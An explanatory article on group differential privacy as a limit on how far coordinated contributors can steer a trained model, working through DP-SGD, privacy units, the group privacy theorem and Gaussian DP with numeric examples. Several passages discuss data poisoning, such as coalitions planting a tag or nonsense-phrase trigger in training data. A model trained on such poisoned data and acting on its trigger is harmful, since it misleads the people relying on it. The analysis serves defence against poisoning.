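# Group differential privacy as a limit on how far coalitions can steer a trained model

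## What differential privacy caps, and what counts as a coalition

Differential privacy (DP) is a mathematical condition that requires an algorithm to produce nearly the same distribution of results whether or not any one person's record is in its data. Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced it in 2006 to protect the people behind published statistics. Developers now also train models under it. *VaultGemma* (2025), for example, presents what was then the largest language model with publicly released parameters to have a formal DP guarantee from the start of its training.

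The condition also matters for reasons other than secrecy, because many people supply the data for a shared model and some of them may want to change how it turns out. *Crowding Out the Noise* (Solanki, Bhange and colleagues, 2026) describes job applicants who all put the same formatting tag in their résumés, so that a model that sorts applicants by skill learns to link the tag with a sought-after skill. Attackers can use the same method to cause harm. If a developer trains the model so that no one person can change it much, the number of people who would have to act together to do so depends on what exactly DP limits and on what counts as one member of the group.

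### The guarantee for one record

Take two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except for a single record. Such datasets are neighbours. Let M be the training algorithm, which makes random choices as it runs, and let S be any set of models that it might produce. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbours and every S,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

ε and δ form the privacy budget, and smaller values mean a tighter limit. Suppose, with invented figures, that S contains every model that obeys the applicants' tag, and that training without Ana's résumé has a 1% chance of producing such a model. At ε = 1 and δ = 0.000001, adding her résumé can raise that chance to at most 2.718 × 1% plus δ, or about 2.7%. At ε = 0.1 and the same δ, the maximum is about 1.1%.

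The inequality also holds with D and D′ exchanged, and for the set of models outside S. This matters when the outcome was already likely. If its starting probability is 50%, multiplying by 2.718 gives 136%, which sets no limit. But the probability of failure also starts at 50% and cannot fall below 50% ÷ 2.718, or about 18%, so the probability of success cannot exceed about 82%.

Budgets in practice are often looser than this. *How to DP-fy ML* (Ponomareva, Hazimeh et al., 2023) reports that analysts usually choose ε below 1 for simple statistics but allow values up to 10 in deep learning. Since e^10 is about 22,000, the formula at ε = 10 doesn't usefully limit the effect of even one record, unless the outcome was extremely rare without it.

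The δ term is added to the bound that the factor sets. In the worst case, a record could, with probability δ, cause an outcome that would never occur without it. Among n such records, the expected number of these events is nδ, so the usual advice is to keep δ far below 1/n. With the Gaussian noise that most private training uses, the guarantee weakens more gradually, because a somewhat larger ε holds where the stated one does not.

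All these probabilities come from the random choices made during training. If the firm trained its model 1,000 times without Ana's résumé, about 10 runs on average would produce a model that obeys the tag. With her résumé, at most about 27 would. But the firm trains only once, and the model it gets either obeys the tag or does not. DP limits the chance of getting a model that obeys the tag, but it does not weaken the tag in a model that has already learned it. Behaviour enters the guarantee only through S, which can be any test that a model passes or fails, including a test of its answer to a single prompt.

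### Why a privacy guarantee limits influence

The definition was meant to stop someone who sees the trained model, and perhaps knows every other record, from working out whether Ana's record was in the training data. Suppose Ana could raise the chance that the model obeys the tag from 1% to 50%. Anyone who saw the tag work could then multiply the odds that she had taken part by 50. A guarantee that caps this multiplier at about 2.7 also limits her effect on the outcome to that factor, because both are the same ratio of probabilities.

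Economists adopted this reading early. *Approximately Optimal Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy* (2010) treats DP as a strict bound on each contributor's influence, and credits McSherry and Kunal Talwar with observing that people with so little influence have little reason to lie about their data.

The limit also holds against deliberate manipulation. DP makes no assumption about the distribution of the data or about the one record that differs (Ponomareva, Xu et al., 2025, *How to DP-fy Your Data*). The same limit therefore applies to a résumé engineered for maximum effect as to an ordinary one. Unlike most defences against bad data, DP doesn't rely on assumptions about what bad data looks like, but it limits honest contributors' influence just as much.

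### What counts as one record

A "record" is whatever the developer decides to protect as a whole, and this choice is the privacy unit. *A General Approach to Adding Differential Privacy to Iterative Training Procedures* (2018) names the two usual choices in machine learning. Under example-level DP, neighbouring datasets differ in one training example. Under user-level DP they differ in everything that one user contributed. (Item-level DP is a convenient name for guarantees whose unit is a single example or a single label.)

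The size k of a coalition is the number of units it controls, so it depends on the choice of unit as well as the number of members. Ten people who each supply 50 labels form a coalition of size k = 500 under an item-level guarantee and k = 10 under a user-level one. The same ε therefore places a much weaker limit on their influence under the item-level guarantee.

A developer can narrow the gap by limiting how much each person contributes. *Scalable contribution bounding to achieve privacy* (2025) describes a way to select records so that no user is associated with more than b of them. With b = 5, an item-level guarantee has to cover at most 50 records from the ten people, however many labels they submit. A record such as an email can belong to several people, and the method counts it toward each person's limit.

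Developers mostly see accounts and cannot be sure which ones belong to the same person. The 2025 survey by Ponomareva and colleagues gives the example of a person with two accounts, whose effective ε rises from 1.0 to 2.0. A coalition that opens fake accounts raises its k in the same way. A unit can also be larger than a person. If all the data from one hospital were a single unit, the guarantee would limit the hospital's combined influence. Few developers could do this, because private fine-tuning of language models typically needs at least tens of thousands of units, and almost no datasets cover that many hospitals.

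Label DP protects only the labels. Its neighbouring datasets differ in the label of one example, while the rest of that example stays fixed. It therefore limits the influence of a coalition of annotators who judge texts that somebody else supplies. A coalition that also writes the texts can affect the model through them, and label DP does not limit that effect.

Under the common convention, neighbouring datasets differ by the addition or removal of one record, which fits the case of a user who opts out of training. The datasets then differ in size, which is somewhat inconvenient when training models, so *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning* (2025) adopts a close variant that replaces the record with a blank one. A stricter convention allows any record to replace any other, which can change a result about twice as much. If every record is a number between −1 and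 1, removing one changes the sum by at most 1, while replacing −1 with +1 changes it by 2.

A coalition of newcomers who send in extra data adds records, while a coalition of existing users who alter what they would have sent replaces them. Under an add-or-remove guarantee, each replacement counts as one removal and one addition, so ten such existing users count as twenty newcomers.

### How DP-SGD limits each contribution

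Most private training of neural networks uses DP-SGD, short for differentially private stochastic gradient descent. Ordinary gradient descent improves a model in many small steps. For each example it computes a gradient, a list of numbers showing how the error on that example would change with each of the model's parameters, and it then moves the parameters in the direction that reduces the error. DP-SGD changes this in two places, by clipping and by adding noise. One step runs as follows:

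1. Draw a random batch, in which each of the N records appears with probability B/N.
2. Compute a separate gradient for every record in the batch, and shrink any gradient longer than a fixed length C down to that length.
3. Add up the clipped gradients.
4. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the sum.
5. Divide by B and move the parameters a small distance η against the result.

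In symbols, with θ for the parameters and gᵢ for the gradient of record i,

θ_new = θ − (η/B) · (Σ clip(gᵢ, C) + noise).

Clipping makes the guarantee possible, because a single strange example can have an enormous gradient that no fixed amount of noise would mask. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (2025) makes the same point about ordinary statistics, where the analyst must first limit how much each unit can add to a total.

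Clipping limits each record's gradient separately, so the pushes from a coalition's records can still add up within a single step. Suppose there are a million records, the expected batch size is 5,000 and σ = 1. One record can push the sum by at most C in any direction, and the noise in that direction has a standard deviation of C, so the push is hard to tell from chance. A coalition with 1,000 records will have an average of five in each batch. If those five gradients are at full length and point the same way, together they push the sum by 5C, which is five standard deviations of the noise.

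A user-level guarantee requires clipping each user's total contribution to a training step. In an experiment on the Enron emails, *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning* (2026) averages the loss over a sample of each user's emails, computes one gradient per user from that average, and clips the gradient before adding noise. The clipping length therefore limits each user's influence on a step, even if they have thousands of emails.

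Training takes thousands of such steps, and each one adds to the privacy loss. The simplest rule adds up the ε and δ of all the steps, but this overstates the total. Developers instead use a program called a privacy accountant, which tracks the accumulated loss more closely and takes into account that any one record is absent from most batches. In the 2023 guide, Ponomareva and colleagues work out a case with the same million records, batch of 5,000 and σ = 1. At δ = 0.000001, one pass through the data gives ε = 0.59 and a hundred passes give ε = 4.62, about eight times as much. A record that training visits a hundred times still counts once towards k, because the accountant's total already includes the repeated visits.

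The usual accounting assumes an observer who sees the noisy gradient of every step. Most people see only the finished model, so the real limit on influence over that model may be tighter than the stated ε suggests. The limit may also be looser, because the credit for an example's absence from a batch requires truly random batches, and many training systems instead shuffle the data and go through it in order. The 2023 guide describes reporting the stronger figure anyway as common but inaccurate. A limit on coalitions computed from such an ε may not hold.

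### Who adds the noise

DP-SGD as described above is a form of central DP, in which a trusted collector holds the raw data and adds the noise. Under local DP, each contributor randomises their own data before sending it, so the collector never sees the original. The oldest method is randomised response, in which a person flips a yes-or-no answer with a known probability. Local DP must make any two possible inputs from a person hard to distinguish using that person's report alone, which takes far more noise overall. If each of 10,000 people adds noise of size 1 to a number, the noise in the total has size 100. Methods that combine the reports inside secure hardware or under encryption can reach a similar guarantee for the total with noise of about 1/100 from each person, so the noise in the total has size of about 1.

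More noise in the total reduces accuracy, but it also masks the influence of larger coalitions. Local DP, unlike central DP, relies on contributors to add the noise. A coalition member who controls the device that adds it may be able to skip that step and send whatever report suits the group. The formula doesn't cover this case because it assumes that every contribution passes through the randomiser.

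### Steering as a change in probability or payoff

Steering means raising the probability that training produces a model with a property the coalition wants. If that probability is p₀ with the data the members would otherwise have supplied and p₁ with their coordinated data, their gain is p₁ − p₀. The baseline may be honest data, in which case the members replace records, or no data, in which case they add them.

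Many aims can be achieved in part. The applicants, for example, care about the share of tagged résumés that the model sorts as they wish. Any such aim can be written as a payoff u between 0 (nothing achieved) and 1 (everything achieved). Pai and Roth (2013), in *Privacy and Mechanism Design*, state DP in terms of payoffs. When δ = 0, changing one record multiplies the expected value of any non-negative payoff by at most e^ε. A property that a model either has or lacks is the special case where u is always 0 or 1.

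With a positive δ, the limit for payoffs between 0 and 1 becomes

E[u(M(D))] ≤ e^ε · E[u(M(D′))] + δ.

The expected payoff is the average, over all thresholds t from 0 to 1, of the probability that u exceeds t. The definition of differential privacy limits each of those probabilities, and averaging the limits gives the bound above. If the applicants could expect 20% of tagged résumés to go their way without Ana's record, adding it at ε = 0.1 can raise that to at most about 22%. For ε up to 1 and δ = 0, no single record can raise the expected payoff by more than 2ε.

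Pai and Roth also point out that if no report changes the outcome much, every report is nearly optimal for the person making it, whether or not it is honest. DP therefore removes most of the reward for lying but doesn't give anyone a reason to tell the truth.

Studies of collective action usually measure a coalition as a share of the data, as Solanki and colleagues do, but the DP limit depends on the number of records the coalition controls, k. For k records ε becomes kε, so the limit on what a coalition can gain stays small only while k is well below 1/ε. One per cent of a million records is k = 10,000, and one per cent of ten million is k = 100,000. At a fixed ε, the guarantee therefore weakens against a given share as the dataset grows, although a developer with more data can usually train a useful model with a smaller ε.

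## How the guarantee for one record extends to k records

Under the group privacy theorem, the ε that holds for one record becomes kε for k records. The theorem assumes only the guarantee for one record, and its proof applies that guarantee k times. The δ term also grows, and at the privacy budgets common in machine learning, it often makes the bound useless.

### Changing one record at a time

Let D₀ be the dataset with the records that the coalition's members would otherwise have supplied, and let D_k be the dataset with their k coordinated records. Change the records one at a time, in any order. This gives a chain of datasets D₀, D₁, …, D_k in which each is a neighbour of the next. Write pᵢ for the probability that training on Dᵢ produces a model in the set S. The guarantee for one record applies at every link of the chain:

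pᵢ₊₁ ≤ e^ε · pᵢ + δ.

Two links therefore give

p₂ ≤ e^ε · (e^ε · p₀ + δ) + δ = e^(2ε) · p₀ + (1 + e^ε) · δ.

Each further link multiplies everything on the right by e^ε and adds another δ. After k links, p₀ has the factor e^(kε), and δ has the factor 1 + e^ε + … + e^((k−1)ε). That sum is a geometric series, so the result is

p_k ≤ e^(kε) · p₀ + δ_k, where δ_k = δ · (e^(kε) − 1) / (e^ε − 1).

*The Complexity of Differential Privacy* (Vadhan, 2017) proves the theorem this way, then rounds the δ term up to k · e^(kε) · δ, which is easier to remember. *Errata to the Complexity of Differential Privacy* (Vadhan, 2017) adds that 1/(e^ε − 1) can replace the factor k. The resulting bound is tighter once k exceeds roughly 1/ε and almost equals the exact sum.

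The datasets in the middle of the chain only connect the two ends, and nobody trains a model on them. The theorem also holds no matter how well the coalition's members coordinate, because the guarantee for one record already covers engineered data.

In the invented example of the job applicants, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.000001, Ana's résumé alone could raise the chance that training produces a model that obeys the tag from 1% to at most about 1.1%. If ten applicants add their résumés, the factor is e^1 and the limit is about 2.7%, the same as for a single record at ε = 1. The limit is about 7.4% for twenty applicants and above 99% for forty-six, at which point the guarantee no longer offers useful protection.

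The factor e^(kε) is the smallest that holds for every ε-differentially private algorithm. Suppose an algorithm publishes a count after adding Laplace noise, whose density falls by a factor of e^ε for each unit of distance from zero. Changing one record can move the count by 1, and changing k records can move it by k. When the count moves by k, the probability density of any result outside the range between the old and new counts changes by a factor of exactly e^(kε).

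Vadhan shows that ε needs to grow only about as fast as the square root of k when a developer instead runs k private algorithms on the same data and accepts a slightly larger δ. Each run draws fresh noise, so some results suggest that a record is present and others suggest that it is absent, and much of this evidence cancels out. A coalition's records are all subject to the same noise and can all shift the model in the same direction, so their effects need not cancel.

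The bound must also grow with k if the algorithm is to learn anything. Vadhan notes that the definition stops being useful when ε is below 1/n, where n is the number of records. Then nε is below 1, so even replacing the whole dataset could not multiply the probability of any outcome by more than e. A model trained this way would hardly depend on its data. A developer who wants a useful model must therefore accept that a large enough group can change it.

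### A limit on the coalition's expected payoff

The same chain works for aims that a coalition can achieve in part. Let U₀ be the expected payoff, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the members supply the data they would otherwise have supplied, and let U_k be the expected payoff with their coordinated records. The one-record limit for payoffs has the same form as the limit for probabilities, so k links give

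U_k ≤ e^(kε) · U₀ + δ_k.

Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, prove the equivalent result for an attacker who wants to reduce a cost. If the cost is the shortfall 1 − U, their theorem becomes

1 − U_k ≥ e^(−kε) · (1 − U₀ − δ_k).

It helps to check both inequalities, because one often gives a useful limit where the other does not. Suppose that 20% of tagged résumés would get the result the applicants want without any effort on their part, and that ε = 0.1 with a negligible δ. For ten records, the first inequality limits the expected share to about 54%. For twenty records, it gives a limit of 148%, which rules nothing out. The second inequality still helps at twenty records. It keeps the shortfall, which starts at 80%, from falling below 80% ÷ e², or about 11%, so the expected share cannot exceed about 89%.

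Rearranging the theorem gives a minimum coalition size. When δ = 0, a coalition needs at least ln(τ)/ε records to multiply an expected payoff by τ. Ma and colleagues state the same minimum for dividing a cost by τ. Doubling a payoff takes at least seven records at ε = 0.1 and at least one at ε = 1.

### Where the bound runs out

For outcomes that could easily go either way, a common and reasonable rule of thumb is that differential privacy protects against coalitions smaller than 1/ε and fails against larger ones. For rare outcomes, this rule is too pessimistic when δ is zero. A positive δ creates a separate cut-off on coalition size that doesn't depend on the outcome.

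Take outcomes near even odds first, with δ = 0. The theorem limits both the probability of success and the probability of failure:

p_k ≤ e^(kε) · p₀ and 1 − p₀ ≤ e^(kε) · (1 − p_k).

The gap between p₀ and p_k is largest when both hold with equality, which happens at p₀ = 1/(e^(kε) + 1). The gap is then

(e^(kε) − 1) / (e^(kε) + 1) = tanh(kε/2).

The largest increase in an outcome's probability that the theorem allows is 0.46 at kε = 1, from 27% to 73%, and 0.76 at kε = 2, from 12% to 88%. The theorem therefore allows a coalition of size 1/ε to turn a probable failure into a probable success, but it rules out a change from almost never to almost always. The limit weakens steadily as k grows, with no threshold at k = 1/ε.

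For more than one record, even tanh(kε/2) overstates the possible shift, because it applies the two inequalities only once, at the ends of the chain, although both hold at every link. *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Dong, Roth and Su, 2019) derives the exact limit for a group by applying the full one-record limit repeatedly. When many records each have a small ε, this result implies that the largest possible shift is 1 − e^(−kε/2), which is 0.39 at kε = 1 and 0.63 at kε = 2. The difference is modest, but it shows that the textbook theorem overstates what a coalition could do even when ε is all we know about the algorithm.

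The limit stays useful for larger coalitions when the outcome is rare. If an outcome has probability p with honest data, the limit e^(kε) · p stays below 1 until k reaches ln(1/p)/ε. For a one-in-a-million outcome, ln(1/p) is about 13.8, so the limit lasts for nearly fourteen times as many records as the shorthand suggests, or about 138 records at ε = 0.1. Beyond that point the inequality for failure still applies, so under pure DP (δ = 0) no coalition can make an outcome certain unless it was certain already. But the guaranteed probability of failure is by then only about one in a million, which would give a developer little reassurance.

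A positive δ changes this. Once δ_k reaches 1, the theorem allows any outcome to have any probability, even an outcome that could never occur with honest data. Solving δ_k < 1 for k gives

k < ln(1 + (e^ε − 1)/δ) / ε.

At δ = 10⁻⁵, the largest k that satisfies this is 92 for ε = 0.1, 12 for ε = 1 and 2 for ε = 8. Vadhan's rounded δ term would give 72, 9 and 1, so the exact sum is worth using. The largest k grows only logarithmically as δ shrinks. At ε = 1, reducing δ from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻¹⁰ raises it from 12 to 23.

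The δ term can become excessive well before the cut-off. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2024) warn in *Calibrating Noise for Group Privacy in Subsampled Mechanisms* that this can happen at a moderate group size such as 64. At ε = 0.1, a group of 64 records raises a δ of 0.00001 to about 0.06. The coalition could then have a 6% chance of an outcome that honest data would never produce. At ε = 1, the formula gives a δ term above 10^22, which is far too large to guarantee anything.

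The cut-off comes from this formula, and a more careful calculation softens it a little. The exact method of Dong and colleagues also applies the inequality for failure at every link. With that method, thirteen records at ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001 can raise the probability of an otherwise impossible outcome to at most 91%, which is still a limit but too weak for a developer to rely on.

### What the whole privacy curve adds

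Most algorithms that use Gaussian noise satisfy an (ε, δ) pair for every value of ε, with a smaller δ as ε grows. An algorithm that satisfies (1, 0.00001) may also satisfy (0.5, 0.004) and (1.5, 0.000000001). The full set of pairs is the algorithm's privacy curve. The basic theorem uses only one point on this curve, so its bound must hold for even the worst algorithm that satisfies that pair. *Tight Group-Level DP Guarantees for DP-SGD with Sampling* (Ganesh, 2024) gives this as the reason the theorem's bound is unlikely to be tight for any specific algorithm, and computes the limit for groups directly from the steps of DP-SGD.

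Reporting a single pair instead of the full curve loses a lot of information, even for one record. In *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*, Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025) examine a privately trained image classifier with a reported budget of (8, 0.00001). Going by that pair alone, an observer who wrongly reports a given record's presence in the data 10% of the time could correctly detect it more than 99.9% of the time, whereas the full curve shows that the rate of correct detection is at most 61%.

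These rates also limit steering, as in Ana's case, because they are the probabilities of the same outcome without and with the record. If the property a coalition wants had a 10% chance without one record, the full curve would limit that chance to 61% with it.

Gaussian DP summarises a whole curve in one number, μ. An algorithm satisfies μ-Gaussian DP if telling two neighbouring datasets apart from its output is at least as hard as telling whether a single number came from a bell curve centred at 0 or from one centred at μ, both with standard deviation 1. Let Φ(z) be the probability that a standard bell curve gives a value below z, and let Φ⁻¹ be the inverse, which turns a probability into a position on the curve. Then one record can raise a probability from p₀ to at most

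p₁ ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₀) + μ).

In other words, if probabilities are written as positions on the bell curve, one record can move a position by at most μ. The extension to groups follows immediately. Each link in the chain moves the position by at most μ, so k links move it by at most kμ:

p_k ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p₀) + kμ).

This is the kμ rule that Dong and colleagues prove. It has no δ term that grows with k until the bound no longer limits anything. An outcome with probability 0 keeps probability 0 however large the coalition is, and the limit on any other outcome's probability approaches 1 as the coalition grows but never reaches it. The largest possible shift in any probability is 2Φ(kμ/2) − 1, which occurs when the probability rises from below 1/2 to the same distance above it.

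*Concentrated Differential Privacy* (2016), by Mark Bun and Thomas Steinke, offers another way to keep more of the curve. It addresses how awkwardly (ε, δ) guarantees add up over many analyses. Its parameter ρ limits averages of the ratio between the two sets of probabilities, whereas the original definition limits the largest ratio. For a group of k records, ρ becomes k²ρ. This agrees with the kμ rule, because ρ equals μ²/2 when the noise is Gaussian, so multiplying μ by k multiplies ρ by k². Both rules reflect the fact that k records can move the centre of the bell curve k times as far while its width stays the same.

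Under both rules, the guarantee weakens as the group grows. If an algorithm has a Gaussian curve that passes through (ε, δ) = (1, 0.00001), holding δ at 0.00001 for ten records requires an ε of about 14. The basic theorem gives a lower ε of 10, but its δ grows to 0.13. For rare outcomes, the Gaussian rule's guarantee is much better despite the higher ε, because its δ stays small.

A developer has to show that the curve is close to Gaussian before using the kμ rule. Gomez and colleagues prove that a single (ε, δ) pair with a positive δ does not imply any finite μ, because the pair allows an algorithm that, with probability δ, produces exactly the model that one contributor asked for. Pure DP does imply a finite μ, but a large one. At ε = 1 it is 1.23, more than four times the μ of a Gaussian curve that passes through ε = 1, δ = 0.00001.

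For DP-SGD, Gomez and colleagues calculated the curves across a range of settings, using the add-or-remove convention and truly random batches, and found them close to Gaussian. Their rule of thumb for a close fit is noise of at least σ = 2 and at least 400 steps. With those settings, the Gaussian summary overstates the largest possible shift from one record by at most two percentage points. They choose μ so that the Gaussian limit is never stricter than the true one, so the kμ rule remains valid even where the fit is imperfect.

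The table compares three budgets, all at δ = 0.00001. The values of μ come from Gomez and colleagues, and the other figures come from the formulas above, using unrounded μ. A shift of 0.11 means a rise of 11 percentage points, such as from 45% to 56%.

| Calculated for δ = 0.00001 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 1 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest shift from one record, from ε alone | 0.05 | 0.46 | over 0.99 |
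| Largest k that still limits a one-in-a-million outcome, if δ were 0 | 138 | 13 | 1 |
| Largest k before the δ term reaches 1 | 92 | 12 | 2 |
| μ, if the curve is Gaussian | 0.03 | 0.27 | 1.67 |
| Largest shift from one record, Gaussian curve | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.60 |
| Largest shift from ten records, Gaussian curve | 0.13 | 0.82 | over 0.99 |
| Fewest records that could bring a one-in-a-million outcome to even odds, basic theorem | 86 | 12 | 2 |
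| The same, Gaussian curve | 147 | 18 | 3 |

The Gaussian curve matters most for small groups. At ε = 8, the bound from ε alone allows one record to have almost any effect, while the Gaussian bound limits the shift to 0.60, which is a real but weak restriction. For larger groups, the Gaussian bound improves on ε alone by a factor of less than two in the number of records. However the curve is read, a developer who knows only the algorithm's privacy budget cannot conclude that ε = 8 meaningfully restricts ten records acting together.

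Suppose a model trained on honest data has a one-in-a-million chance of obeying some strange instruction, the privacy budget is (ε, δ) = (1, 0.00001), and a coalition controls ten records. The basic theorem multiplies the starting chance by e^10, or about 22,000, which gives 2.2%. It then adds a δ term of 12.8%, for a total limit of about 15%. Most of this limit comes from the δ term, which allows for a rare, complete failure of privacy.

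Under the Gaussian rule, a chance of one in a million corresponds to position −4.75 on the bell curve. Ten records move it by 10 × 0.27 to about −2.05, which corresponds to a chance of about 2%. For the same reported budget and ten records, this limit is one-seventh of the limit under the basic theorem. The limit rises to almost 25% for fifteen records and nearly 75% for twenty, so the guarantee doesn't rule out that a coalition with twenty records is likely to succeed.

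### Robustness as a consequence of privacy

The limit stays useful for larger coalitions when the outcome is rare, so a private algorithm that almost never fails on honest data must also withstand some corrupted data. Let β be the probability that honest training fails, meaning that it produces a bad model by whatever standard the developer chooses. If the algorithm is private with δ = 0, a coalition of size k can raise the probability of failure to at most e^(kε) · β. For example, if β is one in a billion and ε is 0.1, the probability of failure stays below 1 in 40,000 even with 100 corrupted records.

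Kristian Georgiev and Samuel Hopkins made this argument in 2022, and Hopkins and co-authors developed the connection between privacy and robustness further in 2023. If the developer shows that the algorithm is private and that it works with very high probability on honest data, resistance to corruption follows, so the developer needs no separate defence.

To cover a fixed share of the data, however, β has to be very small. At ε = 1, the argument covers one per cent of a million records only if β is below e^(−10,000), a decimal point followed by more than 4,300 zeros. Some statistical methods can realistically meet this requirement, because β can be derived from the noise distribution. When an algorithm adds Laplace noise to an average, for example, the chance that the noise exceeds a given error falls exponentially as the dataset grows, so β shrinks fast enough to cover a coalition that holds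 a fixed share of the records.

The δ term must also be tiny, because the limit on failure includes δ_k however small β is. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.00001, the argument gives no guarantee beyond 92 records, even for an algorithm that never fails on honest data. Covering a thousand records at ε = 0.1 would require δ below about 4 × 10^(−45). An algorithm with a Gaussian curve avoids this problem because its guarantee has no fixed δ, but its failure probability must still be tiny.

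For a neural network, β is hard to establish. There is rarely a proof that training will almost never produce a bad model, so the developer would have to estimate β by training many times with fresh randomness and counting the failures. If 1,000 runs produce no bad model, the developer can be 95% confident that β is below about 0.3%. At ε = 1 and δ = 0, that keeps the limit on the probability of failure below 100% for a coalition of five records. Ten times as many runs, again without a failure, would add two or three records to that number. Confirming a β of one in a million would take about three million runs without a failure, which is impractical for any model that is expensive to train.

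A developer cannot fully avoid this by arguing that the coalition's target is obviously rare. It is plausible that a nonsense phrase would almost certainly never switch a model into another language by chance, but "almost certainly never" could mean one in a thousand or one in a trillion. At ε = 1, the coalition would need about twenty-one more records in the second case than in the first before the guarantee stopped limiting it. Aims such as a slightly more favourable view of a product are harder still to guard against, because honest training often produces them in part, and then the limit for outcomes near even odds applies.

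### The smallest coalition that might succeed

All these results give upper bounds on influence. If the theorem rules out success for every coalition of up to 92 records, a coalition needs at least 93 to succeed, but 93 may not be enough. A training program that ignores its data and always returns the same model satisfies every privacy budget, including (8, 0.00001), and no coalition can steer it. For real algorithms, the number of records a coalition needs lies between the theorem's minimum and the whole dataset, and the budget alone doesn't determine where.

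The same logic applies to poisoning certificates, which use such bounds to guarantee that a classifier's answer stays the same if an attacker changes up to a stated number of training records. Beyond that number, the answer may still stay the same, but the certificate no longer guarantees it. Ma and colleagues built attacks on two kinds of private learner that worked once they could alter enough records, but achieved less than the theorem allows. Stronger attacks might have narrowed that gap, and exact accounting for the algorithm might narrow it further by showing that some of what the theorem allows can never happen.

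## A noisy average and a noisy vote

A published average and a vote between two models are simple enough that we can calculate what a coalition can actually do and compare it with the group privacy theorem's limit.

### How far 100 people can move an average

Suppose 10,000 people each rate a chatbot between 0 and 1, and the developer publishes the average. Changing one rating moves the average by at most 1/10,000, or 0.0001. To satisfy pure DP at ε = 1, the developer adds Laplace noise with a scale equal to that largest change divided by ε, which is also 0.0001. The noise exceeds t in either direction with probability e^(−t/0.0001), so the published figure misses the true average by more than 0.001 about once in 22,000 releases.

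If 100 of the raters coordinate, the theorem's factor is e^100, a number with 44 digits, so the guarantee excludes nothing of practical interest. Yet 100 people can move the average by at most 100 × 0.0001 = 0.01, for example from 0.60 to 0.61, and only if all of them would have given a 0 and now give a 1.

The theorem is so much more pessimistic because DP measures whether someone could detect the coalition's ratings in the published figure. Detection is easy here, even though the coalition shifts the average by only 0.01, because the noise is much smaller than that. An observer who knows what the average would otherwise have been, and who infers manipulation whenever the published figure is above 0.605, will be wrong about once in 10^22 cases.

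The coalition's gain depends on what its members want. If their payoff is the published average, they gain 0.01. A single rater could raise this payoff from 0.60 to at most 0.6001, but the theorem's bound is about 0.85. More generally, if the payoff never changes by more than L times the change in the average, k people out of n gain at most L × k/n. Suppose the chatbot's designers receive a bonus that rises steadily from zero at an average of 0.5 to its full amount at 0.7. Then L is 5, and 100 raters can raise the expected bonus by at most 5% of the full amount.

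This limit comes from the fixed rating scale and the division by 10,000, not from the noise. The noise is zero on average, so the coalition shifts the expected figure just as far with it as without it. The limit depends on the coalition's share of the ratings. Among a million raters, 100 people could move the average by only 0.0001, but at ε = 1 their group privacy factor would still be e^100.

This calculation works for an average because each rating affects the average in a fixed proportion. Training examples don't affect a language model's answers in such a simple proportion, so a developer can't assume that a small coalition will change those answers only slightly.

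### When a small movement decides everything

Suppose the developer will adopt a new content policy only if the published average exceeds 0.5, and honest ratings average 0.495. The noise would have to exceed 0.005, which is 50 times its scale, for the policy to pass. The chance of that is ½ × e^(−50), or about one in 10^22.

Each coalition member who gives a 1 in place of a 0 raises the average by one noise scale. Until the average reaches 0.5, each change multiplies the chance of adoption by e, the most the theorem allows for one record at ε = 1. The chance is 0.3% with 45 members, 50% with 50, and 99.7% with 55. A coalition of 50 is the smallest that the theorem allows to bring adoption to even odds.

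These figures assume that every member's honest rating would have been 0. If their honest ratings were 0.495, like the overall average, each member could add only about half as much. A hundred of them would raise the average to 0.50005 and the chance of adoption to about 70%.

More noise would limit the coalition but make the developer's decision less reliable. At ε = 0.01, the noise scale is 0.01, and 100 members can raise the chance of adoption from 30% to at most 70%. But even without any manipulation, the developer would adopt the policy 30% of the time when the honest average was below the threshold.

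A wide margin gives better protection. If the published average is 0.53 at ε = 1, 100 people almost certainly did not decide the outcome, because without them the average would still have been about 0.52 or more. So even at a fixed ε, whether a given coalition can change the decision depends on how close the honest result is to the threshold.

### A vote between two models

Some decisions have no number to which a developer could add noise. If users vote on which of two models to release, the result is one model or the other. In 2007, McSherry and Talwar, in *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy*, introduced a method for such choices, now known as the exponential mechanism. It gives each option a score and picks one at random, with a strong preference for high scores. When the score is a count of votes, the probability of choosing a model is proportional to

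e^(ε × votes / 2).

The exponent is divided by 2 because one changed vote can affect a model's probability in two ways. It can raise that model's weight by a factor of e^(ε/2), and it can lower the total weight by up to the same factor. Together these change the probability by a factor of at most e^ε. McSherry and Talwar left the exponent undivided and stated the guarantee as 2ε, which is equivalent.

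With two models, A and B, the odds in favour of A are e^(ε × lead / 2), where the lead is A's votes minus B's. At ε = 0.1 and a lead of 50 votes, the odds are e^2.5, or about 12 to 1, so B wins 7.6% of the time. Each person who switches from A to B reduces the lead by two votes, so 25 switches erase the lead and make the odds even.

| Voters who switch to B | Lead of A | B's chance, ordinary majority | B's chance, noisy vote | Limit from the basic theorem |
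|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0% | 7.6% | 7.6% |
| 5 | 40 | 0% | 11.9% | 12.5% |
| 10 | 30 | 0% | 18.2% | 20.6% |
| 25 | 0 | tie | 50% | 92.4% |
| 50 | −50 | 100% | 92.4% | 99.4% |

The 25 voters multiply B's odds by 12.2, which equals e^(kε) for k = 25. But the theorem limits probabilities, and B's probability rises by a factor of only 6.6, from 7.6% to 50%. The theorem would allow it to reach 92.4%. Under the theorem, a coalition needs at least 19 voters to bring B to 50%, and in this vote it needs 25.

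When an outcome stays rare, its odds and probability are almost the same, so a coalition can change its probability by almost exactly the full factor of e^(kε), as with a count published with Laplace noise. If A leads by 200 votes, B's chance is about 1 in 22,000. After 25 people switch, it is about 1 in 1,800, which is higher by a factor of almost exactly e^2.5.

The noise also gives every coalition some influence, while ensuring that no single voter is ever decisive. In an ordinary majority vote where B trails by 50 votes, five voters switching to B don't change the result, but 26 do. In the noisy vote, five switchers raise B's chance of winning by about four percentage points, and 26 bring it only slightly above 50%.

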